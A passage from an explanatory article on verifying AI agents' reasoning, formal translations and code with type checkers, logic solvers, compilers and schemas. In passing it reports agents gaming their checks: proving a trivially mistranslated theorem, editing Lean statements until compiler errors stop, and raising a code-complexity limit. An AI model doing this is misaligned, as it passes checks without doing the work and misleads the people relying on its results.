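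A wrong label can also make the checker reject a right answer. In another example, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the question asks for the total. The model correctly computed 500 − 60 = 440 and 500 + 440 = 940, but it labelled the 60 as a count. The subtraction therefore failed the unit check, which left only one of the two operations valid, so the strict gate rejected the run. Perrier presents this as a success because the written derivation subtracts a count from dollars, but it is a false alarm for a user who wants the right total.

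### How much the gates add

Perrier tested the system on 199 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Under the relaxed gate, 87.2 per cent of accepted runs had the right answer, against 40.9 per cent of rejected ones. Under the strict gate, the figures were 91.6 and 42.4 per cent. The underlying counts imply that the strict gate rejected about 90 per cent of the wrong runs but also 38 per cent of the right ones. A rejection is therefore a good reason to try again or ask for a review, but unlike a violated invariant, it doesn't prove an error.

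The main result is a much larger improvement, but a lot of it probably came from writing out the steps. The relaxed gate reached an accuracy of 69.8 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for a baseline that gave only an answer, with no written reasoning. Even the rejected runs were right about twice as often as the baseline. A fairer comparison would be ordinary written reasoning with a vote among three attempts. Perrier's code has a stage for running such baselines, but the main results include only the answer-only one.

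A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the gate. When Perrier counted the votes of all runs, accepted or not, accuracy was 35.7 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 63.5 per cent for the share of all runs that were right. Each question had three runs, and when the vote is wrong, at most one of them can be right. If the vote was right on 35.7 per cent of questions, at most 57 per cent of runs were right.

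The number of runs is also unexplained. Three attempts at 199 questions make 597 runs, but the tables show 1,200. The relaxed gate accepted 586 runs on 140 questions, which should have had only 420 runs. The gates probably separate better runs from worse ones, because the gap between accepted and rejected runs is so wide, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

The strict gate's overall accuracy was lower, at 54.3 per cent, because the scoring counted missing answers as wrong. The gate accepted no run for 87 of the 199 questions. On the other 112, the reported accuracy implies about 108 right answers, or 96 per cent. Someone who can pass the unanswered questions to a person may therefore prefer the strict gate.

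The experiment also doesn't show that the typed steps caused the answer, since a model could settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. Perrier compared the typed programs of accepted runs with the model's prose reasoning. Every operation matched a line of the prose in 43 per cent of cases, but in 19 per cent fewer than half of the operations did. Perrier acknowledges that the written steps need not drive the model's computation. This matters less to someone who only needs a correct result than to someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, because a valid derivation from true premises supports its conclusion however the model found it.

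### Checking steps with a logic solver

Many arguments involve rules and facts that arithmetic types can't express. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir et al., 2025) translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language with terms for "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It then uses Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. A new step follows from the established facts if they can't all be true while the step is false, and contradicts them if they can't all be true while the step is true.

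Often a step neither follows from the established facts nor contradicts them, because people leave obvious premises unstated. The system then uses a language model to supply a premise from the question, a source document or common sense, and checks the step again. If the step still doesn't follow, the system reports it as ungrounded. It also reports any step that it can't translate.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The claim that Charlie is at most 18 doesn't follow from his birth year alone, but it does follow once the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. According to the source document, a child qualifies if under 21 and living with a parent, so it also follows that Charlie qualifies.

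Feng and colleagues add that if the step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", the solver would have found a contradiction. But the solver would not find one with the premise as they wrote it, because a ten-year-old is both at most 15 and at most 18. It would also need the other half of the common-sense fact, that someone born in 2005 must be at least 17 by the end of 2022 or, in general, that age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one. The system should still flag the step as ungrounded, but the example shows how easily translation can omit part of a fact.

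The team ran the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of small artificial collections of facts and rules, BioASQ of biomedical questions, and SARA of questions about tax law. The last column of this table follows from the published totals:

| System and test | Solutions accepted | Right answers among accepted | Right answers among rejected |
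|---|---|---|---|
| Perrier, relaxed gate | 49% | 87% | 41% |
| Perrier, strict gate | 43% | 92% | 42% |
| Feng and colleagues, ProofWriter | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| Feng and colleagues, BioASQ | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| Feng and colleagues, SARA | 15% | 87% | 79% |

The logic check was most informative on ProofWriter, whose questions are already close to formal logic. On the biomedical questions, accepted solutions were barely more likely than rejected ones to have the right answer. Some rejected solutions may have reached the right answer through a faulty step, but these figures don't show how many. Rejecting those solutions would still be useful.

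Most of the passes also depended on premises that the model supplied. When the team stopped the model from adding premises, the system accepted only 3.3 per cent of solutions on ProofWriter, 2.9 per cent on BioASQ and 0.6 per cent on SARA. The solver guarantees that a conclusion follows from the premises, but a false premise can support a false conclusion. Feng and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the premises. It found 84 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable on the tax questions and 93 per cent on the biomedical ones. A person can also review the premises, which are more explicit in the list than in the original prose.

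In physics, false premises may be a larger problem than invalid steps. A step checker could catch many mistakes in mathematics or logic, but it could miss a wrong formula that an agent states as a premise. In *CMPhysBench*, misused concepts made up 66.5 per cent of GPT-4o's errors, whereas mathematical and logical errors typically made up 20 to 30 per cent of a model's total. These shares are rough because GPT-4o classified the errors.

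### Correcting dimensions before the calculation

A program can also check the labels before any calculation depends on them. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) presents an agent that looks for dimensionless combinations of physical quantities, which engineers use to compare systems of different sizes. A language model reads a description of the problem and assigns a list of exponents to each quantity. An algebra program then finds every combination in which the dimensions cancel.

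If the model assigns a wrong dimension, the algebra can go wrong without an error message. One test problem concerned a generator in which a conducting fluid flows through a magnetic field. In some trials, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, interpreted the symbol η as magnetic diffusivity, an area per unit of time, when it stood for electrical resistivity. The dimensions of resistivity and magnetic field both include electric current, so the current can cancel. With η misinterpreted, only the magnetic field involves current, so nothing can cancel it. The algebra would still find two dimensionless combinations, the correct number, but neither would contain the magnetic field.

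To catch such mistakes, the agent retrieves matching entries from a library of 247 physical quantities. GPT-5 mini compares the proposed dimensions with those entries, and if it finds a conflict, the first model can revise. Because a model makes the comparison, this is closer to a review with reference books than to a purely formal check. Cheng and colleagues tested it on ten problems, each in two wordings, with three models and ten repetitions, making 600 trials. They allowed one revision per trial.

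| Model that assigned the dimensions | Success before revision | Success after revision | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89.0% | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.0% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% | 2.0 |

The weaker models made some basic mistakes. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave a temperature difference the dimension of time. Revision fixed about 83 per cent of the failures from each of the two weaker models. The strongest model gained least because it failed only 7 of its 200 trials at first, and revision fixed 4 of those. Current frontier models would probably also gain little on textbook quantities like these.

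The experiment has no control in which the models revise their work without feedback, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt. For the two weaker models, some may also come from the knowledge of the stronger model that did the checking. Six trials failed because the checker's corrections and citations were inconsistent, even though every dimension was correct from the start.

A simpler approach is to tell the model to use dimensional analysis and let it do the checking itself. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of hint on 380 physics problems that an expert can solve quickly with a principle such as symmetry, conservation or dimensional analysis. Hints about the relevant principle did not significantly raise overall accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, went from 28.4 to 29.5 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 from 8.9 to 11.6 per cent.

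The results for dimensional analysis alone were more mixed. On one set of these problems, which included irrelevant complications, a hint raised Claude's accuracy from 30 to 65 per cent and DeepSeek's from 30 to 55. But the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 80 to 70. Each set had only about 20 problems, so small changes mean little. Xu and colleagues suggest that models usually identify the right principle but apply it wrongly. If so, a general reminder should help less than a report that one particular exponent is wrong. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that prompting alone won't make models follow physical constraints, and that agents need tools to verify their work. But this is a position paper, and neither it nor *PhySense* compares hints with specific feedback on the same problems.

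### When the formal statement means something else

A type checker can't tell whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence it came from. Consider the theorem "between any two different fractions there is a third". A model might translate it into a formal language in one of these ways:

- It drops the word "different". The statement is now false, because no fraction lies strictly between ½ and ½.
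- It replaces fractions with whole numbers. The statement is false again, because no whole number lies between 1 and 2.
- It drops the word "between", so that the statement says only that a third fraction exists. This is true but trivial.

All three versions pass the type checker. Someone trying to prove the first two will probably notice that they are wrong. The third is more dangerous, because an agent can prove it easily and present a valid proof of a statement nobody asked about.

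*Sage* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean, lists three faults that the compiler can't detect. A translation may leave out a condition, use an empty placeholder instead of a real definition, or include the answer to the problem in the statement itself. A simple program can look for one symptom by counting uses of "sorry", the Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof. A translated statement should contain it only once, where its own proof will go, so more uses suggest that the model has skipped something difficult.

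Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations compile but are unfaithful. They gave eight systems 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. For every system, the share of translations that compiled was higher than the share counted as faithful, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

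The team's own agent, which was built on GPT-5.2 and could search for definitions and compile its drafts, had the largest gap. Its translations compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements but passed as faithful for only 57.7 per cent. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the faithfulness test. By majority vote, they judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful, so at least 27 per cent of the translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

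Compiler feedback accounted for most of the improvement in the agent's compilation rate, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing a statement until the error messages stop may remove the condition that caused them. Anyone who lets an agent repair its translations should therefore compare the final version with the original sentence again.

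Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83 per cent of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21 per cent of its own when it had only one attempt and no tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the newer models' 54 rejected translations and found real translation errors in only 4, and most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 had written some of the translations it reviewed, but Zhang and colleagues had first checked the review method against human verdicts on other translations.

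*FormalRx* (2026) describes three ways to test whether a translation is faithful. The first is to compare it with a formal statement already known to be correct, if one exists. The second is to translate it back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original sentence. This often misses errors, because the second translation can hide them. For instance, a model given a slightly wrong version of a famous theorem may write down the famous theorem instead. The third is to compare the formal statement directly with the original sentence, as the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study did. Whichever method a team uses, it should report compilation and faithfulness separately. *MathAtlas* (2026), a collection of advanced mathematics for testing translation, does this, and counts a translation as correct only if it both compiles and has the right meaning.

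A proof assistant can help with the first method by trying to prove that two translations are equivalent, even if they look different. Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that a human expert had confirmed and compared them with other accepted translations of the same statements. Lean proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent, including 67 that were written differently. The other 70 were undecided, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ.

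If there is no confirmed translation to compare against, someone could ask two different models to translate the same sentence and try to prove the results equivalent. A proof of equivalence would rule out mistakes that only one model made, but models often make the same mistakes, and those would pass. A person should therefore still read the formal statement, and any new definitions it uses, before relying on a proof of it.

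## Type checking the code an agent writes

Most of the code that agents write is ordinary software, where a type check proves much less than it does in Lean. But nobody has to translate anything from prose first, and good type checkers exist for most popular languages. The main decision is whether to run one while the model is generating code, so that a badly typed line never reaches the file, or after each edit, so that the agent can read the errors and fix them.

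### Checking while the model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software that runs the model draws one according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, another program can reject the token drawn. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a program that does this using TypeScript's type rules.

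An ordinary type checker can't do the job, because it judges finished programs and would find fault with almost any half-written one. Mündler and colleagues use a prefix test instead, which determines whether any continuation could turn the text so far into a complete program without type errors. Generation then works like this:

1. The software draws a token from the model's probabilities.
2. The prefix test examines the text with the new token added.
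3. If the text can still become a valid program, the token stays and the model goes on to the next one.
4. If it can't, the software sets that token's probability to zero and draws again.
5. The model may stop only when the program is complete and well typed.

In one of their examples, the task was to write a function that decides whether a piece of text is a whole number. CodeLlama 34B, a 2023 model from Meta, converted the text to a number called num. It then began a call to parseInt, a built-in function whose first argument must be a string (a piece of text). At that point the line ended with "parseInt(num". Here are five ways to continue:

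| Continuation | Effect | Syntax check | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ; | Ends the line with a bracket still open | rejects | rejects |
| ber | Turns num into number, a name that nobody has declared | accepts | rejects |
| | Calls num as if it were a function | accepts | rejects |
| , 10) | Passes a number where parseInt needs a string | accepts | rejects |
| .toString() | Converts num to a string | accepts | accepts |

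Without constraints, CodeLlama chose ", 10)" and the program didn't compile. With them, it chose ".toString()" and finished the program correctly.

The prefix test relies on an automaton, a program that moves from state to state as it reads each character. Each state records which part of the code the text has reached and which types matter there. After "parseInt(num", the state records that the text is inside the first argument of parseInt, that num is a number, and that the argument must be a string. Mündler and colleagues built the automaton so that every state it can reach can lead to a finished program. A new token fails if it leads to no state.

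`num` has the wrong type at this point, but that isn't an error yet, because the rest of the expression may produce the right type. To check, the program searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. One edge leads from `number` through `.toString` to a function that returns a string. A second edge, calling that function, leads to `string`, the required type. The program therefore accepts the text so far, and it also uses the search to determine which continuations to allow.

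The checks slow generation moderately. In a test with the smallest model, the first sample passed the checks 99.4 per cent of the time. The median time per problem rose by 39 per cent on one set of problems and 52 per cent on another.

### Why fewer compiler errors meant few extra correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models worked on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. On average, 94 per cent of the compilation errors were type errors, and the rest were syntax errors such as a missing bracket. When the models wrote programs from scratch, type constraints cut the number that failed to compile by 74.8 per cent on HumanEval and 56.0 per cent on MBPP. (Elsewhere the paper gives 75.3 and 52.1 per cent, which fit its table better.) Perfect syntax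 constraints would have cut failures by only 9.0 and 4.8 per cent.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5 to 5.5 per cent for writing new programs and translating existing ones. On HumanEval, the average across the six models rose from about 57.5 to 59.3 per cent.

The published totals explain most of the difference. The six models wrote 3,816 programs for HumanEval. Only 292 failed to compile, while about 1,300 compiled but failed their tests, which type constraints could not prevent. The constraints reduced the 292 to 94, but only about 70 of the 198 extra programs that compiled gave the right answers. These extra programs were more often correct when a better model wrote them. Across both collections, 17 of 26 were correct for Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, but only about 15 of 99 for the 2-billion-parameter version.

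The 94 per cent figure is easy to misread for the same reason. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* quotes it correctly but then invites readers to imagine 94 per cent of their failures going away. In this experiment, programs that didn't compile made up only about 18 per cent of the failures on HumanEval and 27 per cent on MBPP.

Some of the type errors would also have been harmless. JavaScript's parseInt automatically converts a number to a string, so the line the compiler rejected would have run the same way as the corrected one. The experiment counted any program that didn't compile as wrong, so part of the small gain in correctness came from satisfying the compiler.

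Constraints helped more when a model had to fix a program that had failed to compile. The pass rate rose by 37 per cent in relative terms, though from a low base. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model got stuck in a loop and never finished. In one case, the constraints stopped CodeLlama from sorting a number, so it used ".toString" instead and then kept adding string operations until it reached its length limit.

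### Valid code that the constraints reject

The constraint program covers only part of TypeScript, whose official compiler has more than 427,000 lines of code. The program doesn't handle imports, types the programmer defines, or calls to a function that appears later in the file. In their tests, Mündler and colleagues worked around these gaps by first letting the model write without constraints, then applying them only when the result didn't compile.

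In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same constraints to every program, using the same six models. Programs generated without constraints passed significantly more tests in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. Qwen2.5 32B, the best model, solved 82.3 per cent of the HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3 per cent with them.

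A problem about palindromes shows how the constraints can spoil a good program. The model would naturally have called a helper named isPalindrome and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraint program rejected the call because the helper was not yet defined, so after the letters "is" the model had to pick a name that already existed. It picked isNaN, a built-in test for values that aren't numbers, and the result compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, being forced to choose another name sent the model into an endless loop.

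Such cases were common. Of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints and that compiled, 982 (23 per cent) failed the constraint program's test. The constraint program was close to sound but far from complete. A false alarm also does more harm here than after an edit, because an agent that reads a mistaken error message can leave the code alone, while a model under constraints has to write something else.

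Biagiola and colleagues also trained two of the models to write code that the constraint program accepts. That raised Qwen's constrained score to 77.6 per cent, still below the 82.0 per cent it got by writing freely. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) gives a more general reason for modest results. Constraints remove badly typed programs, but they don't teach the model the type system, so its choices among the well-typed programs don't improve and may get worse. It is probably better to keep the original arrangement, in which the model writes freely first and is constrained only after a failure.

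The evidence for current models is thin. Neither experiment applied type constraints to a model with more than 34 billion parameters. Biagiola and colleagues did test complete syntax constraints on larger models writing configuration files. The smallest model they tested improved a lot, but an 80-billion-parameter model from 2026 did not improve. Stronger models make fewer type errors on short exercises, so they have less to gain, though they may still benefit in rarer or stricter languages. Mündler and colleagues cite a test on difficult problems in Rust, which has an unusually strict compiler. Three models from 2024 and early 2025, now far out of date, wrote programs that failed to compile 18 to 39 per cent of the time.

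Most people can't use the method with a commercial model because it needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which providers don't usually release. Providers could run the checks themselves, as some already do for data formats.

### Running the compiler between statements

*Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks code during generation with the ordinary compiler, so no special type checker has to be written. The system pauses at boundaries such as the end of a statement or function, converts the unfinished code into a form the compiler can read, and compiles it. If the code compiles, the system saves it as a checkpoint. If not, the system returns to the last checkpoint, adds the error message to the model's instructions, and lets the model try again.

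Sometimes the mistake is on an earlier line than the one where the compiler reports the error. In Rust, passing a message to a function can transfer ownership of it, so that later lines can't use it. If a later line prints the message, the compiler reports an error at the print statement. Rewriting that statement won't help, because the fix is to pass a copy of the message to the function in the earlier line. When the same error keeps returning, the system therefore goes back further, first to the start of the surrounding block and then to the start of the function.

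Zhou and colleagues compared this with letting the model finish a program and then repair it from the compiler's errors, with the same limit on tokens. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, checking along the way raised the share of programs that passed the final check from 72.3 to 82.0 per cent for translation from C to Rust, and from 33.3 to 46.0 per cent for adding types to JavaScript programs. It also used fewer tokens, because the model generated less code that built on mistakes. The pass rates measure whether the compiler and a related style checker accepted the code, and the JavaScript programs had no tests to show whether they still worked. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, so Zhou and colleagues could use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

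### Returning errors after each edit

For an agent built on a commercial model, the practical option is to run the checker on the files after an edit and return its errors to the model as text. The simplest version is a loop that stops when the code compiles. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested this with 16 models on 699 small tasks in C, allowing up to five attempts at each. Access to the compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

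The programs' similarity to reference solutions stayed about the same. Kjellberg and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models fixed the errors without changing what the programs did, but they didn't test whether the programs gave the right results. If their interpretation is right, many of the repaired programs would have kept any logic errors they already had.

Pyrefly's *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment on larger tasks that used tests to check whether the agent had succeeded. Pyrefly is Meta's type checker for Python, and the team that makes it ran the experiment, so the team has an interest in the outcome. Python doesn't require type annotations, and projects differ widely in how many they have. In well-typed code, feedback from a type checker raised the agent's success rate from about 80 to 84 per cent. The agent also took fewer steps and generally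 finished faster.

In poorly typed code, the feedback had no meaningful effect on success. The type errors distracted the agent, which started to fix imports, missing attributes and mismatched functions in neighbouring code instead of the bug it was supposed to fix. Those errors could be real, but they were unrelated to the bug.

The comparison between the two kinds of code is weaker than it looks, because several things changed at once:

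| | Well-typed code | Poorly typed code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Meta's internal benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, from open-source projects |
| Type checker | Pyre | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 |
| Effect on success | About 80% to 84% | None of note |

Any of these differences could account for part of the result. Meta's engineers were using Pyre when they wrote the code, so the better outcome didn't come from Pyrefly itself. The talk's transcript doesn't give the number of tasks. With 500 tasks, chance alone would produce a 4-point gap in roughly one experiment in ten. The team's open questions include whether the result would repeat on well-typed open-source code and with newer models.

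### When and how to report a type error

The Pyrefly team tried several ways of delivering the errors and concluded that delivery matters at least as much as the errors themselves. Checking after every edit worked best. A single check at the end came too late, because the models never went back to fix anything. Sending the results as a separate message worked better than attaching them to the notice that an edit had succeeded. Telling the agent when the checker found no errors also helped, because it saved the agent from going over its work again.

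Offering the checker as an optional tool isn't enough. The Pyrefly team found that models often ignore tools they have only been told about, so it wrote its own simple agent that ran the check automatically. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, measured a similar habit. A language server is a program that looks up facts about code, such as where a function is defined or what calls it, using much of the same analysis as a type checker. When three Claude models had to find the file that needed changing, they used the language server for at most 6 per cent of their searches and plain text search for the rest. When they had to list every call to a function, they used the language server about half the time.

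The models may have had good reason to ignore the language server for the first task. The strongest model succeeded in all 18 runs with text search alone, but in only 89 per cent of runs when told to try the language server first. On the second task, the language server removed the false matches, which had made up about a quarter of the text search results, but the agent still found only two-thirds of the real calls. An automatic type check would catch some of the missed calls. If an agent changes what a function accepts and overlooks a caller, the checker reports that caller, provided that both have type annotations.

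To keep old errors from distracting the agent, its developers can run the checker before the agent starts, save the errors it finds, and afterwards report only new ones. The check should still cover the whole project. Suppose an agent changes a function so that it returns a price as text, such as "12.50", instead of a number. The edited file may pass the check while three other files that add up prices now fail. The agent caused these new errors, so it should see them. The Pyrefly team's results suggest that this filtering would help, but the team didn't test it directly.

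Models also respond differently to the same errors. In Pyrefly's experiment, Claude fixed almost anything it was shown, so irrelevant errors easily distracted it. OpenAI's Codex models concentrated on the task and needed firmer measures before they dealt with errors at all. The team expects this behavior to change with new versions, so it makes sense to test the setup again after changing models.

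The wording of error messages can also help. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a practitioner's account of building a web application with agents, describes replacing a code-checking tool's standard messages with short instructions on how to respond. The message about TypeScript's "any" type, which turns off type checking for a value, told the agent to add a proper type or give a reason for leaving it out. Agents often got around the limit on how complicated a function could be by raising it. They did this with no other limit, and the developer later discovered that this rule had no such instructions. The account also warns that each new set of rules produced both useful and irrelevant complaints, which could push an agent into needless rewriting.

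### Adding annotations first

If type checking helps only in well-typed code, an obvious step is to add the missing types before the agent starts. Some checkers do little without them. According to *PyTy* (2024), which describes a tool for repairing Python type errors, the Pyre checker reports errors only in functions with at least some annotations. A clean report on an unannotated file may therefore mean that the checker examined little of it.

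Language models can now do much of the work of adding type annotations. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) removed the annotations from a tenth of the files in each of several Python projects and had GPT-5.5 restore them. The model got 93.1 per cent right with help from a program that analyses the code, and 92.7 per cent right in an ordinary coding assistant. The analysis mainly saved money, by avoiding unnecessary calls to the model.

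At 93 per cent accuracy, many functions will still contain a wrong annotation. If errors were independent, a function's five annotations would all be right only about 70 per cent of the time. A wrong annotation can make the checker report an error in correct code, as SA4U did when it guessed a variable's unit wrongly. It would be sensible to add annotations as a separate task, run the tests, and have someone review any reported errors before giving them to an agent as facts.

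### What share of bugs a type checker catches

Most attempts to measure this used code written by people, before agents were common. Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, collected 400 bugs that developers had reported and fixed in public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they took the version just before the fix, added type annotations by hand around the faulty lines, and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. They allowed themselves ten minutes per bug. A simple example is a function that should add two numbers but receives 3 and the text "0". JavaScript joins them and prints "30". If the function's inputs are annotated as numbers, both checkers report the mistake.

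Each checker caught 15 per cent of the bugs. Given the sample size, the true share for such bugs is probably between about 11 and 19 per cent. Gao and colleagues argue that the figure understates the benefit of types, because these bugs had already survived testing and review, and a type checker would also have caught many mistakes that never became public. But they knew where each bug was and how its developer had fixed it, so a team would get the same result only if it annotated its code thoroughly and fixed every error. The checkers missed bugs such as wrong conditions, badly formed database queries, and code that did not meet its specification.

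Results for Python depend heavily on annotations. In *The Power of Types* (2024), a type checker found 4.95 per cent of real bugs in programs without annotations, and many of the type-related ones were simple mistakes such as an undefined variable. The paper cites earlier work in which mypy, a widely used checker, found about 15 per cent of bugs in annotated programs.

If the 15 per cent figure also held for agents, a type checker could expose about three of the failures of an agent that fails 20 tasks out of 100. Fixing all three would raise its success rate only from 80 to 83 per cent. This is close to the Pyrefly result, but that may be a coincidence, since agents make different mistakes from people and the tasks weren't the same.

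Type checkers that don't rely on annotations can raise far too many alarms. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Unit Test Generation for Precise Type Error Detection*, note that Pyinder, an advanced checker for Python, gave tens of thousands of warnings but identified only 34 real type errors. Even 10,000 warnings would mean about 300 for each real error, so an agent that tried to act on them all would spend nearly all its time on code that works.

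Yang and colleagues propose looking for type errors by running the code. Their system starts from a function that might fail and works backwards through the functions that call it, using a language model to infer what kind of input could reach that function and crash it. The model then writes a test with such an input. In the data-analysis library pandas, one test passed a date through four functions and exposed a comparison between a date and a whole number. The system found 34 of 69 known type errors and raised 13 false alarms, while Pyinder found 5 and raised 21. Running the code is slower than checking it without running it, and covers only the inputs tried, but each failure comes with an example that an agent can use to reproduce it.

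### Comparing whole languages

Type checking looks less effective in comparisons between projects in typed and untyped languages than in experiments on individual bugs. A later study, also called *To Type or Not to Type*, compared the quality of applications in the two languages and found that bug fixes made up 20.6 per cent of changes in the TypeScript projects and 12.6 per cent in the JavaScript ones. This doesn't show that types cause bugs, because teams may choose TypeScript for larger or harder projects, or may label their bug fixes more carefully. But it is evidence against the idea that adopting a typed language is enough to reduce bugs.

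The evidence on agents is mixed too. In *APEX-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that includes 100 debugging tasks in five languages, models solved 27.3 per cent of the Python tasks on average, but only about 12 per cent of the TypeScript tasks and 10 per cent of the Java tasks. The paper suggests that Python lets an agent run imperfect code and learn from what happens. But the gap may also be due to differences between the tasks in each language, or to the large amount of Python in models' training data.

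*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one company's project, suggests the opposite. When the project switched from a cloud model to one running on its own computers, the repair rate rose from 48.4 to 86.8 per cent for Python but only from 41.7 to 63.3 per cent for TypeScript. The study attributes the smaller rise to TypeScript's compiler, which exposed many of the local model's errors at once, before they became separate repairs. However, the difference between the languages wasn't statistically significant either before or after the switch.

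### Rust in Android

The largest body of evidence comes from Google's Android operating system, where developers write more and more of their new code in Rust instead of C and C++. A C program can read or write memory it shouldn't, for example past the end of a list, and attackers can often exploit such memory-safety bugs. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that uses memory after giving up ownership of it. Rust programs also check list positions as they run, so part of the protection is dynamic.

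*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety bugs fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 per cent. The absolute number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall only because other kinds of bug increased.

The difference in vulnerability density is much larger. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. An estimate based on one bug is uncertain, but five more would raise the Rust figure only to 1.2 per million.

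The one bug was in a block marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its rules. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. Even within those lines, the density is about 5 bugs per million lines, far below that of C and C++. Vander Stoep suggests this may be because unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks, programmers wrap them in safe code that limits the damage, and reviewers examine them more closely. The bug never reached a public release, and a separate protection in Android's memory system would have made it impossible to exploit.

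Google also found that changes in Rust needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Its engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people contribute in both languages, which makes it less likely that Rust attracted better programmers.

Other confounds remain. Google didn't assign projects to languages at random, so easier or cleaner components may have gone to Rust. The bug density in C and C++ reflects many years of searching, whereas much of the Rust code is new and may contain undiscovered bugs. Google also improved its other defences over the same period, and it is reporting on its own policy. These factors could plausibly explain the modest differences in review time, but they are unlikely to explain a more than thousandfold difference in a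 kind of bug that Rust was built to prevent.

An agent that writes in Rust gets the same compiler as Android's developers, but its unsafe blocks don't automatically get the same careful review. And more than 80 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 weren't memory-safety bugs, so Rust's memory rules don't address them.

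## Constraining the form of answers and tool calls

Agents do much of their work by writing short structured records instead of programs. To make a payment, for example, an agent writes a record that names a tool and gives a value for each of its inputs, and ordinary software carries it out. Software can check the record against a schema before the payment is made. Most tools already come with a schema, so the check takes little work to set up.

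### What a schema states

The usual language for schemas is JSON Schema, which describes records written in JSON, a common text format for data. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to pay the landlord 850 euros a month during 2027. The payment tool might have this schema:

| Field | Rule | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| amount | required; a number above 0 and at most 5,000 | 850 |
| currency | required; EUR, GBP or USD | EUR |
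| account | required; text of exactly eight digits | 40718823 |
| start_date | required; text in the form of a date | 2027-01-01 |
| end_date | optional; text in the form of a date | 2027-12-01 |

*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a schema as a grammar that separates valid records from invalid ones. The validator, the program that applies the schema, may use only the schema and the record. Its verdicts are therefore repeatable, but it can't look up the tenant's balance. Plain JSON Schema also can't compare two fields of the same record. According to json-everything's *Referencing Instance Data*, a limit such as "minimum" must be a fixed number, so a rule that one field must be less than another needs an extension or a few lines of code.

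The agent could get the rent payment wrong in several ways:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the currency | the schema |
| Gives the amount as "eight hundred and fifty" | the schema |
| Gives an end date of 2026-12-01, before the start date | code that compares the two dates |
| Pays 850 euros from an account that holds 600 | code that looks up the balance |
| Pays 580 euros instead of 850 | neither |
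| Gives a valid account number that belongs to someone else | neither |

The last mistake is the most serious, because the bank will carry out the payment. If the record also had to include the landlord's name, the software could compare it with the name the bank holds for the account. This check would catch an agent that copied the wrong account number, but not one that chose the wrong person and gave that person's name and number correctly.

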